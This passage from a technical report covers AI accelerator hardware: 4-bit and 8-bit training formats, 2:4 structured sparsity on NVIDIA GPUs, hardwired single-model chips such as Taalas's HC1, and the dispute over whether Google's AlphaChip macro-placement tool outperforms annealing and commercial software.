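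Adoption may be faster than that projection, because the companies with the largest models rarely publish their formats and tend to adopt new ones early. Four months after the projection, NVIDIA described 8-bit training as widely adopted. Its 4-bit recipe is spreading too. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and Dory1.0-4B both build on it, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes it as part of NVIDIA's standard training software.

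It takes even longer for a new idea to reach a chip. In 2021, Dally's group published its work on scaling small groups of numbers, and the first GPU to use it for 4-bit arithmetic came out in 2024. Dally and Song Han described trainable lookup tables about ten years before Rubin. Automated researchers could shorten these delays by producing convincing evidence sooner, but a format that needs new circuits still has to wait for the next chip.

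## Structured sparsity: a doubling that few users obtained

Dally credits sparsity with a factor of two because NVIDIA's GPUs since the A100 can skip half of the multiplications in a matrix product if the weights that equal zero follow a fixed pattern. Few developers have used this feature for language models, since it requires them to remove half of a model's weights and retrain the rest. In a 2026 test of a model prepared this way, sparsity made prompt processing 27% faster.

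### Pruning and irregular zeros

Pruning means setting the least important weights of a trained network to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running sum, so a chip could skip the multiplication and avoid storing the weight. In 2015, Dally and Song Han found that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy, as Dally recalled in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk. In *Sparse-on-Dense*, Yoon, Ryu and Kim (2026) kept a third of the weights in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and lost no accuracy. When they kept a third of BERT's weights, it lost about 3% on a question-answering test.

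Zeros are hard to skip because they can be anywhere. A systolic array works because every number reaches the right unit on a fixed schedule. A chip that stores only the non-zero numbers has to match each weight to its input. Some of its units also get more work than others, so it needs buffers to even out the load.

SCNN, an accelerator design that NVIDIA published in 2017, multiplied all the non-zero weights in a batch by all the non-zero inputs and then sorted the products into the right sums. Dally now counts it among his failed attempts. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit product, so SCNN had to sort longer numbers than it started with. Adding each product to the right place in memory also used a lot of energy. According to Yoon and colleagues, SCNN's sorting network and queues took up 3.75 times the area of its multipliers.

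Yoon and colleagues tested whether that area would be better used for ordinary multipliers. Their design stores pruned data in compressed form, restores the zeros just before the data enter a systolic array, and multiplies by them. The decompression unit takes up about 2% of the array's area. Per unit of area, the design did 11.9 times as much work as SCNN on AlexNet and 3.3 times as much on VGG-16. These figures come from designs synthesised for a 28-nanometre process, not from finished chips. Specialised hardware did better on some very sparse networks, such as those with 90% of their weights at zero.

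### 2:4 sparsity on one row of weights

NVIDIA made the zeros regular by allowing at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. Here is a row of eight weights, or two groups, with the inputs that the chip has to multiply them by:

| Position in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
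| After pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original weights give an output of 2.8. Pruning keeps the two largest weights in each group, regardless of sign, and the output falls to 1.9. The pattern requires dropping the 0.4 while keeping the 0.2, because they are in different groups. Retraining then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. In this example it restores the output to 2.8, though other inputs would still give slightly different results.

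The chip stores the four remaining values (1.0, 0.3, 0.7 and −0.5) and their positions (0, 3, 0 and 1). It uses the positions to select the matching inputs (1, 3, 2 and 1) and does four multiplications instead of eight. Once the inputs are selected, the work is as regular as in a dense matrix product.

Storing the position of each weight kept takes two bits, so memory use falls by less than half. Eight 8-bit weights take 64 bits, and the compressed version takes 40, a 1.6x reduction. With 4-bit weights, the reduction is only 1.33x.

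### Who used it

In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) point out that NVIDIA's headline rates assume 2:4 sparsity, "which no one uses". Ibarra and colleagues also say that nobody used the feature for weights, and they attribute this to the need to prune and retrain.

"Nobody" is a slight exaggeration. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) cites a 2023 article about search engines as an example of successful adoption after a lot of training, and notes that AMD and Meta support the pattern in their own chips. In December 2024, Red Hat (2024) announced fast routines for running 2:4 models in 8 bits with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. But *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) reports that vLLM and the related tool LLM Compressor removed their 2:4 support in 2026 because few users relied on it. Large companies may use the pattern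 in their own software without saying so.

### Pruning compared with shorter numbers

Developers can also double a chip's peak rate by halving the length of the numbers. Qin compared this with 2:4 sparsity on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, and shorter numbers were clearly better. Matrix products with 2:4 weights in 16 bits ran at 74% of the speed of dense 8-bit ones on an H100, and at 84% and 89% on two other GPUs. The errors were also five to sixteen times as large with 2:4 sparsity.

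The damage from pruning depends on how much of the matrix the dropped weights account for:

e = (sum of the squares of the dropped weights) / (sum of the squares of all weights).

In the row above, e is 0.19/1.65, or about 12%. For normally distributed weights it is 13%, and its square root gives a relative error of 36%. Storing the remaining weights more precisely can't reduce this error, whereas each bit added to a dense format roughly halves the rounding error. Qin calculated both errors for normally distributed data, counting the bits for positions and scales:

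| Bits per weight | Dense format | Error | 2:4 format | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 dense, 9 sparse | 8-bit | 0.6% | 16-bit | 36.4% |
| 5.1 | 5-bit | 5.5% | 8-bit | 36.4% |
| 4.1 | 4-bit | 11.7% | 6-bit | 36.4% |
| 3.1 | 3-bit | 27.4% | 4-bit | 37.3% |

By this calculation, pruning beats rounding only below 3 bits. Developers therefore have little reason to use 2:4 sparsity until they have reached the shortest format their chip can multiply. On the H100 that is 8 bits, and there sparsity does help. Qin served Sparse-Llama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had pruned to 2:4 and retrained, on a single H100:

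| Version | Weights (GiB) | Reading prompts (thousand tokens per second) | Writing 64 answers at once (tokens per second) | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 | 41.4 | 6,424 | 60% |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 | 40.7 | 6,477 | 62% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 8.5 | 58.9 | 8,556 | 57% |
| 2:4, 8-bit | 6.1 | 74.6 | 9,914 | 61% |

The differences on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, are too small to be significant. In 8 bits, sparsity made the model 27% faster at reading prompts and 16% faster at writing. The matrix products sped up about 1.4x, but attention and the other operations took as long as before. In 16 bits, the sparse version gained almost no speed.

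### What retraining recovers

Pruning the 8-bit model without retraining cut its GSM8K score from 55% to 3%. Sparse-Llama's developers retrained the pruned model on 13 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 18 days on one H100 running at 40% of its peak, a tiny fraction of the compute used for the original training.

Retraining is harder to get right than its cost suggests. Qin retrained another pruned copy on a billion tokens of different text. That copy matched Sparse-Llama on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but in 8 bits it solved only 31% of the GSM8K problems, compared with Sparse-Llama's 63%. Developers who checked only perplexity would have missed this gap. Sparse-Llama hasn't fully recovered either, since its perplexity is still nearly 30% higher than the dense model's.

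For 4-bit numbers on Blackwell, NVIDIA also changed the pattern from keeping two weights out of every four to keeping two pairs of adjacent weights out of every four pairs. The new pattern runs 1.4 times as fast as dense NVFP4 but discards about one and a half times as much of the matrix as the old one, as measured by e. Developers can't reuse models they pruned for the old pattern. Converting Sparse-Llama, for example, removes a third of its remaining weights and makes it unusable. After a billion tokens of retraining for the new pattern, Qin's model scored 13% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the dense 4-bit model.

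Pruning fewer weights can avoid the need for retraining. Lee and colleagues applied 2:4 sparsity to half of the weights in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, which hold most of its parameters, and left the other half dense. The average score on four tests of maths, science, coding and following instructions fell only from 71.7 to 70.8, but applying the sparsity to all the feed-forward weights reduced it to 60.3. With sparsity applied to only half of these weights, the model generated text up to 1.2 times as fast on a B200. The feed-forward layers themselves can run at most 1.33 times as fast, because only half of their work runs at double speed.

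*SlideSparse* (Chi, Zou and Wei) instead keeps six of every eight weights and rearranges them into three groups that fit the 2:4 hardware. Its maximum speedup is also 1.33x, but it has to copy some of the inputs, and Lee and colleagues report a gain in writing speed of at most 1.04x on a B200.

Small choices can determine whether such methods work. The pruning algorithm of Lee and colleagues goes through a matrix from left to right and corrects each error by adjusting the columns it hasn't reached yet. The average score was 70.8 with the dense columns on the right and 29.6 with the same columns on the left. Pruning the model took less than two hours on one B200, so automated researchers could quickly try many such variants.

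### Rubin prunes activations while the model runs

NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs can apply 2:4 sparsity to activations instead of weights. The chip sets the zeros as the model runs, so developers don't have to retrain the model. Ibarra and colleagues describe how this works in attention, the part of a language model that looks up information from earlier tokens. The model scores each earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add to 1, and the model uses these shares to average the information stored for the tokens. Rubin computes all the scores but passes only two of every four to softmax. This halves the work in softmax and lets the averaging step run at twice the usual rate.

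Suppose four tokens have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 2. Softmax gives them shares of 64%, 9%, 3% and 24%. If the chip keeps only the two highest scores, their shares rise to 73% and 27%, and the dropped tokens made up 12% of the original total. If all four scores were equal, the dropped tokens would have made up half of it.

As of July 2026, NVIDIA had published no accuracy data for this feature, according to Ibarra and colleagues. An early Rubin benchmark by the cloud company CoreWeave didn't appear to use it. Qin's October results, which come from older GPUs, give some idea of the likely loss of accuracy. Keeping the two highest of every four attention scores raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B only from 7.23 to 7.29. This method was sometimes better than attention in 4-bit or 8-bit numbers at finding information in long texts, but never significantly better on GSM8K.

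Rubin can also prune activations in the feed-forward layers, but the evidence for doing so is much less favorable. When Qin applied 2:4 sparsity to the inputs of all linear layers, perplexity almost doubled, to 14.14. That test included the linear layers around attention, so pruning only the feed-forward activations might do less harm.

On existing GPUs, selecting and compressing the attention scores took so long that the 16-bit multiplication ran at about half the speed of the dense version. Rubin selects and compresses the scores in hardware as they leave the tensor cores' memory, which should remove most of this delay, the main problem Qin found for attention. For feed-forward layers, the main problem is accuracy, which faster hardware can't fix.

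### Other patterns

Chips can support more patterns with little extra area. Taka (2026), in *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, designed blocks for FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The blocks support patterns that keep two weights out of four, one out of three or one out of four. Taka estimates that they increase area by at most 13.3% and run image networks up to 3.52 times as fast as dense blocks, though the networks must still be pruned first.

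*SparseCol* (Shi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by looking for zeros in the bits of each weight. Fewer than 10% of the weights in typical 8-bit models are zero, but a much larger share of their bits are. If eight neighbouring weights all lie between −7 and 7, the top four of their seven magnitude bits are zero. The chip can skip those four positions for the whole group, which in effect gives the group a shorter number format.

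Shi and colleagues built a 16-nanometre chip that does the equivalent of about 13 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim a peak efficiency 6.8 times that of the best earlier sparse processors. The method needs no retraining, although changing a few bits to create more zeros can reduce accuracy by up to 1%.

### A gain that depends on model developers

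NVIDIA's chips have supported 2:4 sparsity since the A100 came out in 2020, but most users have gained nothing from it because model developers did not adopt the pattern. Faster chip design would not have changed that. Automated researchers could help more by pruning and retraining models, which takes little computing power for a model of Sparse-Llama's size, and by checking the results on reasoning tests as well as perplexity. If they succeeded, users who already run the shortest format their chip supports would gain about 1.2x to 1.3x, judging by the measured results. A forecast should include this gain only from the date when developers start to release pruned models.

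## Chips built for one model

Few developers adopted 2:4 sparsity because they had to change their models to suit the chip. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, does the reverse and builds a chip around a finished model. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are built into the circuit. By the company's figures, the HC1 generates text for a single user nearly nine times as fast as its quickest programmable rival, but the chip becomes worthless when people stop using the model. Sohu, a chip from another startup, Etched, is less specialized. It fixes the sequence of operations in a transformer but can load different weights.

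### Weights as wiring

When a language model generates text for one user, the GPU has to read every weight for each token, as Dally explained in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 billion bytes in a 16-bit format. NVIDIA's H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can generate at most 300 tokens a second for that user.

The HC1 keeps the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it prints the metal wiring. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the associated multiplication, but Taalas keeps the method secret.

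*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a different chip, whose fixed weights let it do fewer multiplications. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so the wires bring together all the inputs that share a weight, and the chip adds them up before it multiplies. With weights of 3, 0.5, 3 and 0.5 and inputs of 1, 4, 2 and 6, it computes 3 × (1 + 2) + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 14, using two multiplications instead of four. In gpt-oss-120B, where an output can depend on 2,880 inputs, 16 multiplications replace 2,880. The weights are recorded only in the routes of the wires. Nobody has manufactured this chip, and the paper's results come from circuit layouts and estimates.

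A chip with fixed weights still has to read memory, because attention uses numbers the model stored for earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 65,000 numbers per token. The HC1 keeps them in ordinary on-chip memory, which limits how much text it can handle. If the weights take 8 billion of its 53 billion transistors and all the others were in six-transistor memory cells, the chip could hold about 7,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. The real limit at that precision must be lower, because the chip also needs transistors for other things. The model itself can handle 128,000 tokens. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ROM chip for small devices with denser on-chip memory for the stored numbers, which cuts reads from external memory by 43.6%.

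### Speed and power compared with GPUs

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* collects speeds for Llama 3.1 8B with a single user:

| Chip | Tokens per second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1, public demo | almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
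| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | NVIDIA |

The demo roughly confirms the speed, but the other specifications come only from Taalas. TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process. The die measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that manufacturers can print, and a card uses about 200 watts. Taalas used prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, which suits a chip that can store little earlier text.

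The HC1 is 74 times as fast as the H200 in this table, but part of that gain comes from shorter weights, which a GPU can also use. The HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic admits that this lowers the quality of the answers somewhat and promises standard 4-bit formats for the next generation. NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU reads 8 trillion bytes a second, so with the weights in NVFP4 it could write at most about 1,800 tokens a second for one user. The HC1 is still more than nine times as fast as that limit, with a quarter of the B200's transistors and an older manufacturing process. Several GPUs working together could narrow the gap, at a higher cost per token.

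The advantage is much smaller when a GPU serves many users at once. In Qin's test of the same model in 8 bits, one H100 generated 64 answers at once, at a combined 8,556 tokens a second. At 700 watts, that is 0.082 joules per token, compared with 0.012 for the HC1. If 17,000 tokens a second is the HC1's total output, it produces twice as many tokens as the H100 and uses about a seventh of the energy per token. By Dally's figures for off-chip memory, fetching 8 billion 8-bit weights takes about 1.3 joules. The H100 fetches them once for every 64 tokens, which comes to 0.02 joules per token, whereas a GPU with a single user uses the full 1.3 joules for each token.

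Taalas's cost claims are harder to check. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 20 to 49 cents on GPUs. The Kaitchup calculates in *Taalas HC1* that the HC1 is 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, but this compares Taalas's estimated cost with the price Cerebras charges customers.

### Larger models need many different chips

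The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip. Liu and colleagues use a different method to reach nearly the same density as the HC1. On a 5-nanometre process, they divide gpt-oss-120B among 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each, which gives 7.5 billion parameters per chip.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Chips at 8 billion each | Chips at 20 billion each |
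|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 | 15 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 84 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 350 | 140 |

Every chip in a row holds a different part of the model, so the factory has to make as many different chips as the row contains. Six Rubin GPUs can hold Kimi K3's weights in NVFP4 and could later run another model.

According to The Kaitchup, a 30-chip Taalas system running DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens a second per user was a simulation. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* describes it as something Taalas has already achieved. The system's estimated cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens is about ten times the HC1's.

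ROM could still be useful for storing part of a model. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) points out that the area of a single die restricts an earlier all-ROM design to small models. The paper proposes a chip for robots that keeps some weights in ROM and reads the rest from ordinary memory.

### What a new version costs

To put a new model on the HC1, Taalas changes only two metal layers of the chip. It claims it can go from a model's weights to working cards in two months, but there is little evidence for this so far. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspects a long lead time, because Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 and the chip came out in February 2026. Some of those 19 months must have gone into developing the first chip, so the time Taalas takes for later models will be a better test.

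The masks for a small model should be affordable. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full set costs about $30 million for a 5-nanometre process with 70 mask layers, or an average of $430,000 per mask. Two new masks would therefore cost less than $1 million. Large models need more chips, which would raise the cost to roughly $30 million for DeepSeek R1's 34 chips and $120 million for Kimi K3's 140. These estimates are probably high, because the average includes the most expensive masks, which Taalas may not need to change.

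Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring a model would cost far less if the chips shared most of their masks. The simplest way to hardwire gpt-oss-120B would take more than 200 different chips and $6 billion in masks. Their design stores the weights only in the upper layers of wiring, so every chip can use the same masks for 60 of the 70 layers. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each later change of weights $44.3 million.

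For a small model, the cards themselves may cost more than the masks. A GPU can move on to the next model, but a single-model card has to earn back its price while its model is in use. If electricity and masks are left out, the break-even time is

useful life of a GPU / (work per dollar of the single-model card ÷ work per dollar of the GPU).

If a GPU is useful for five years, the card breaks even after three months if it does 20 times as much work per dollar, six months if it does ten times as much, and 20 months if it does three times as much. Bajic claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build, but Taalas had announced no price at its launch, and the comparison with a GPU that serves many users could be far less favourable.

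Liu and colleagues calculate that over three years their chips would be 12.65 times as cost-effective as H100s if the weights stayed the same, and 8.57 times if the weights were updated every year. Annual updates would remove about a third of the advantage. Both estimates may be too high, because the claim that the chips are 5,555 times as fast as an H100 implies that an H100 generates only 45 tokens a second. The model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and an H100 could read that many from memory roughly a thousand times a second.

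### DeepSeek V3 and the case for programmable chips

Dally argues against specializing chips too much because software researchers keep changing the models. His example is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that combined two changes. Its attention compresses the information stored for each earlier token into a much shorter list of numbers. It also uses many experts, which are separate blocks of weights from which the model chooses a few for each token. Google had used experts for years, but many of the largest language models had not. GPU owners could run DeepSeek V3 with new software, but a chip with the older kind of attention built in could not have run it.

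Any new model makes an HC1 obsolete, even one with the same architecture, but Taalas has designed its process for frequent replacement. It simulated DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as V3, so it evidently thinks it can make new chips when a new model keeps the old architecture. Sohu can load new weights immediately if the architecture stays the same. But if a model needs an operation that Sohu lacks, Etched may have to redesign the logic, which takes much longer than changing two metal layers.

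Sohu also has less to gain. Dally argues that building a particular attention algorithm into a chip "doesn't buy you anything", because matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead of a programmable chip. Removing the rest would make a GPU only about 1.1 times as efficient. Liu and colleagues credit Sohu and the Groq and Cerebras chips, as a group, with 4 to 20 times the energy efficiency of conventional processors. But Groq and Cerebras keep weights in on-chip memory, which saves far more energy than fixing the order of the operations. Dally works for a company that sells programmable chips, but his argument about overhead is sound.

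Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the case for hardwired weights. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a GPU serving one user reads 18 times fewer weights than if the model used them all. A hardwired system needs circuits for all 671 billion, and about 94% of them are idle for any given token.

Better models can cancel the whole gain from a specialized chip. Dally gave the example of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rival VGG with about a tenth of the operations. If a new language model reduced operations that much, a GPU running it could match a chip that was ten times as efficient but could run only the old model.

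### Models that stay in use

AI Central, a newsletter, replies that companies often keep one version of a model for months or years because they have built and tested their software around it. Llama 3.1 8B supports this view, since Cerebras was still selling access to it in February 2026, 19 months after its release. The Next Platform adds that many users complained when OpenAI moved them from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Their complaints suggest that users get attached to a model, but the move also shows that a provider may replace it anyway.

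Owners can also adapt a hardwired model to a new task with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices whose output the chip adds to that of the fixed weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has two matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together contain less than 1% as many numbers. An adapter can change a model's style or teach it a specialised task, but it can't turn an old model into a much better one.

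Small devices may be a better market for single-model chips than data centres, because people replace small devices regularly anyway. *TOM* (2026), a design for such devices, stores weights of −1, 0 and 1 in ROM and assumes that a new model arrives with new hardware, perhaps every year.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Customers could then run a settled model on fixed chips and newer models on GPUs. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, about half of which depends on future conditions. AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when they will appear.

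### Would automated design help?

Design labour is a minor obstacle to single-model chips. Taalas developed the HC1 with 24 employees in two and a half years, which is at most 60 person-years, excluding the work of outside partners. Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Automated researchers would therefore save far more labour on a GPU than on a chip like the HC1. They also couldn't much shorten the two months that Taalas needs for each new model if most of that time goes into making and packaging the chips.

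Automated researchers could help more when the model's architecture changes. Taalas's engineers laid out much of the HC1 by hand, and automated researchers might adapt such a layout to a new kind of attention in days. Etched would probably benefit even more, since a new model architecture can force it to redesign its chip.

But the same automated researchers would presumably also improve the models. If they cut the time a model stays in use from two years to six months, the two-month wait for new chips would take up a third of that time instead of a twelfth, and the cards would have only four months to earn back their price. Single-model chips would then be harder to pay for, even though automation made them easier to design, except in jobs where an old model is good enough.

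## AI systems that design chips

AI tools already help design accelerators. Google has used one to arrange blocks on its TPUs since 2020, and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, contain thousands of arithmetic circuits that another tool designed. So far, the publicly measured gains are small compared with those from tensor cores or shorter number formats. Ordinary software did better than Google's AlphaChip, the best-known tool, in independent tests. Language-model agents can now do much of the design process on their own, but mostly for small chips.

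### How AlphaChip places blocks

Physical layout starts from a list of components and the connections between them. Up to a few hundred of the components are macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. The rest, which can number in the millions, are standard cells, which are small groups of transistors. Engineers place the macros first, and poor placement leads to long wires, which slow signals and use more power. BlackParrot, an open-source processor that researchers use as a test case, has 220 macros. A grid of 30 by 30 positions would allow about 10⁶⁵⁰ ways to place them, including those in which blocks overlap.

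AlphaChip learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a reward for good results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the steps. The software divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. A neural network then puts the macros on the grid one at a time. When all of them are in place, an algorithm that treats wires as springs positions the clusters, and the software calculates a cost:

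cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. The reward is the negative of the cost, so training makes the network repeat the choices that led to a low cost.

The wires don't exist yet at this stage, so the software has to estimate their length. The usual method is to draw the smallest rectangle around the points a wire has to connect and add the rectangle's width and height (Markov, 2024, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*). For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

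Google's researchers presented the method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested it on five blocks of Google's TPUs. The six hours exclude the 48 hours they first spent training the network on 20 other blocks. They also reported that AlphaChip beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s.

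### The tests and Google's objections

Simulated annealing starts from any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it, so that it doesn't get stuck. Usually, it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Cheng and Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, started at a temperature of 0.005, where the program has a 37% chance of keeping a change that adds 0.005 to the cost. By the time the temperature reaches 0.001, that chance is below 1%. The group ran 80 copies of the program at once and paused them at regular intervals to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

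In 2022, a second team at Google wrote that a well-built version of annealing beat the *Nature* method. Google declined to publish the study, and an internal committee found that the data did not support the study's claims. The San Diego group reached the same conclusion as the second team in a 2023 conference paper.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected that the group had not run AlphaChip properly. They said it had skipped pre-training on other blocks, used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect practice layouts, and stopped some of the training too early. It had also used designs for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Goldie and colleagues thought the lack of pre-training mattered most. On Ariane, another open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained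 one produced in six.

They also describe a blind comparison that Google ran in 2020. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. They don't name the programs, because vendors' licences usually forbid public comparisons.

The San Diego group then repeated its tests, and the latest version of its study, from late 2025, answers most of the objections. It used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, 256 collecting processes, up to twice the recommended amount of training, and designs in an open 7-nanometre process. On the one 7-nanometre example that Google has made public, AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's own record, so the group seems to have run it correctly. This table gives the total length of wire, in metres, after commercial software had finished each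 7-nanometre layout:

| Design | Macros | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Annealing | Cadence's commercial program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip's layouts needed 17% to 45% more wire than those of Cadence's program. AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours per design on eight GPUs and 576 processor threads. Annealing took about 10 hours on 80 threads, Cadence's program took between two minutes and just over an hour, and the human experts took less than 12 hours. Goldie and colleagues had complained about comparisons with newer commercial software, but the 2019 version of Cadence's program, which is older than the *Nature* paper, laid out Ariane with only 0.88 metres of wire.

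AlphaChip did use less wire than the human expert on Ariane, and its layouts came closer to their timing targets than annealing's in six of nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. It also finished a design with 532 macros that it had failed to finish without pre-training. However, this took 189 hours, and annealing reached a better score on the placement objective in 10 hours.

### A lower cost but a worse chip

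AlphaChip's results on BlackParrot show a problem that would affect any automated designer. In a 45-nanometre process, AlphaChip achieved a much lower cost than the human expert, but its layout was worse:

| BlackParrot, 45 nanometres | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength term | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Density term | 0.755 | 1.158 |
| Congestion term | 1.053 | 1.260 |
| Cost | 0.970 | 1.263 |
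| Finished wire (metres) | 33.2 | 25.9 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 4,569 | 4,470 |
| Slowest signal late by (picoseconds) | 230 | 97 |

Density and congestion make up 93% of the score AlphaChip is trained to minimize, so shortening the wires does little to lower it. The human expert packed the components more tightly, which made the score 30% higher but the finished wires 22% shorter. Neither layout met the target of 1,300 picoseconds per clock cycle. The human's layout needed 1,397 picoseconds and AlphaChip's needed 1,530, so the human's could run at a clock speed about 10% higher.

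Cheng and colleagues checked how well the cost predicts the finished chip by ranking 30 layouts of Ariane by cost and by the finished chip's wire length, power and slowest signal delay. The rank correlation with cost, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for delay. At 0.05, the layout with the lower cost has the better timing in only 52 or 53 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. An automated researcher could therefore lower this cost without making the chip any faster.

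The results also suggest that the gains from better placement are small. For each of the three 7-nanometre designs, the best and worst layouts differed in power by 1% to 5%. Clock speed can differ more, but still by far less than the sixfold gain from tensor cores.

### Where the dispute stands

According to Goldie and colleagues, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It used another seven in Axion, its data-centre processor. The number for a fourth TPU generation isn't public, but SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026) also credits AlphaChip with layouts in four generations.

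Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't affect the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts suggests that the engineers find the tool useful, but we can't tell from it whether Cadence's program would have done better on the same blocks.

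Both sides could be right about their own chips. Markov points out that in a follow-up study by Google, pre-training improved the layouts only when it used earlier versions of the same design. Google has many earlier versions of the TPU, whose basic architecture has hardly changed since 2017, and the San Diego group has none. AlphaChip might therefore help a company that repeatedly revises one design, but not one that starts from scratch.

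The dispute over Google's use of component positions from a commercial program to group the standard cells seems to be settled. Markov criticised Google for this step, citing tests in which it improved some measures by 7% to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed it and saw no loss of quality, and the San Diego group has since found that it makes little difference.

Neither side is neutral. Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of concealing that he was an author of the unpublished Google study and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A former Google employee has alleged misconduct, which Google's researchers deny.

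The journals haven't settled the matter either. In 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the claims were in question. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that the journal also withdrew a favourable commentary by Kahng, who had changed his mind about the work. In 2024 *Nature* removed the warning, kept the paper and published an addendum. Markov's article now carries a notice that its publisher, the ACM, is investigating its content and disclosures.

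As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had published a successful reproduction. Google could do much to end the argument by publishing results on the public test designs. Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run these benchmarks itself and everyone would be astonished. So far, the public evidence favours the critics on whether AlphaChip beats other software.

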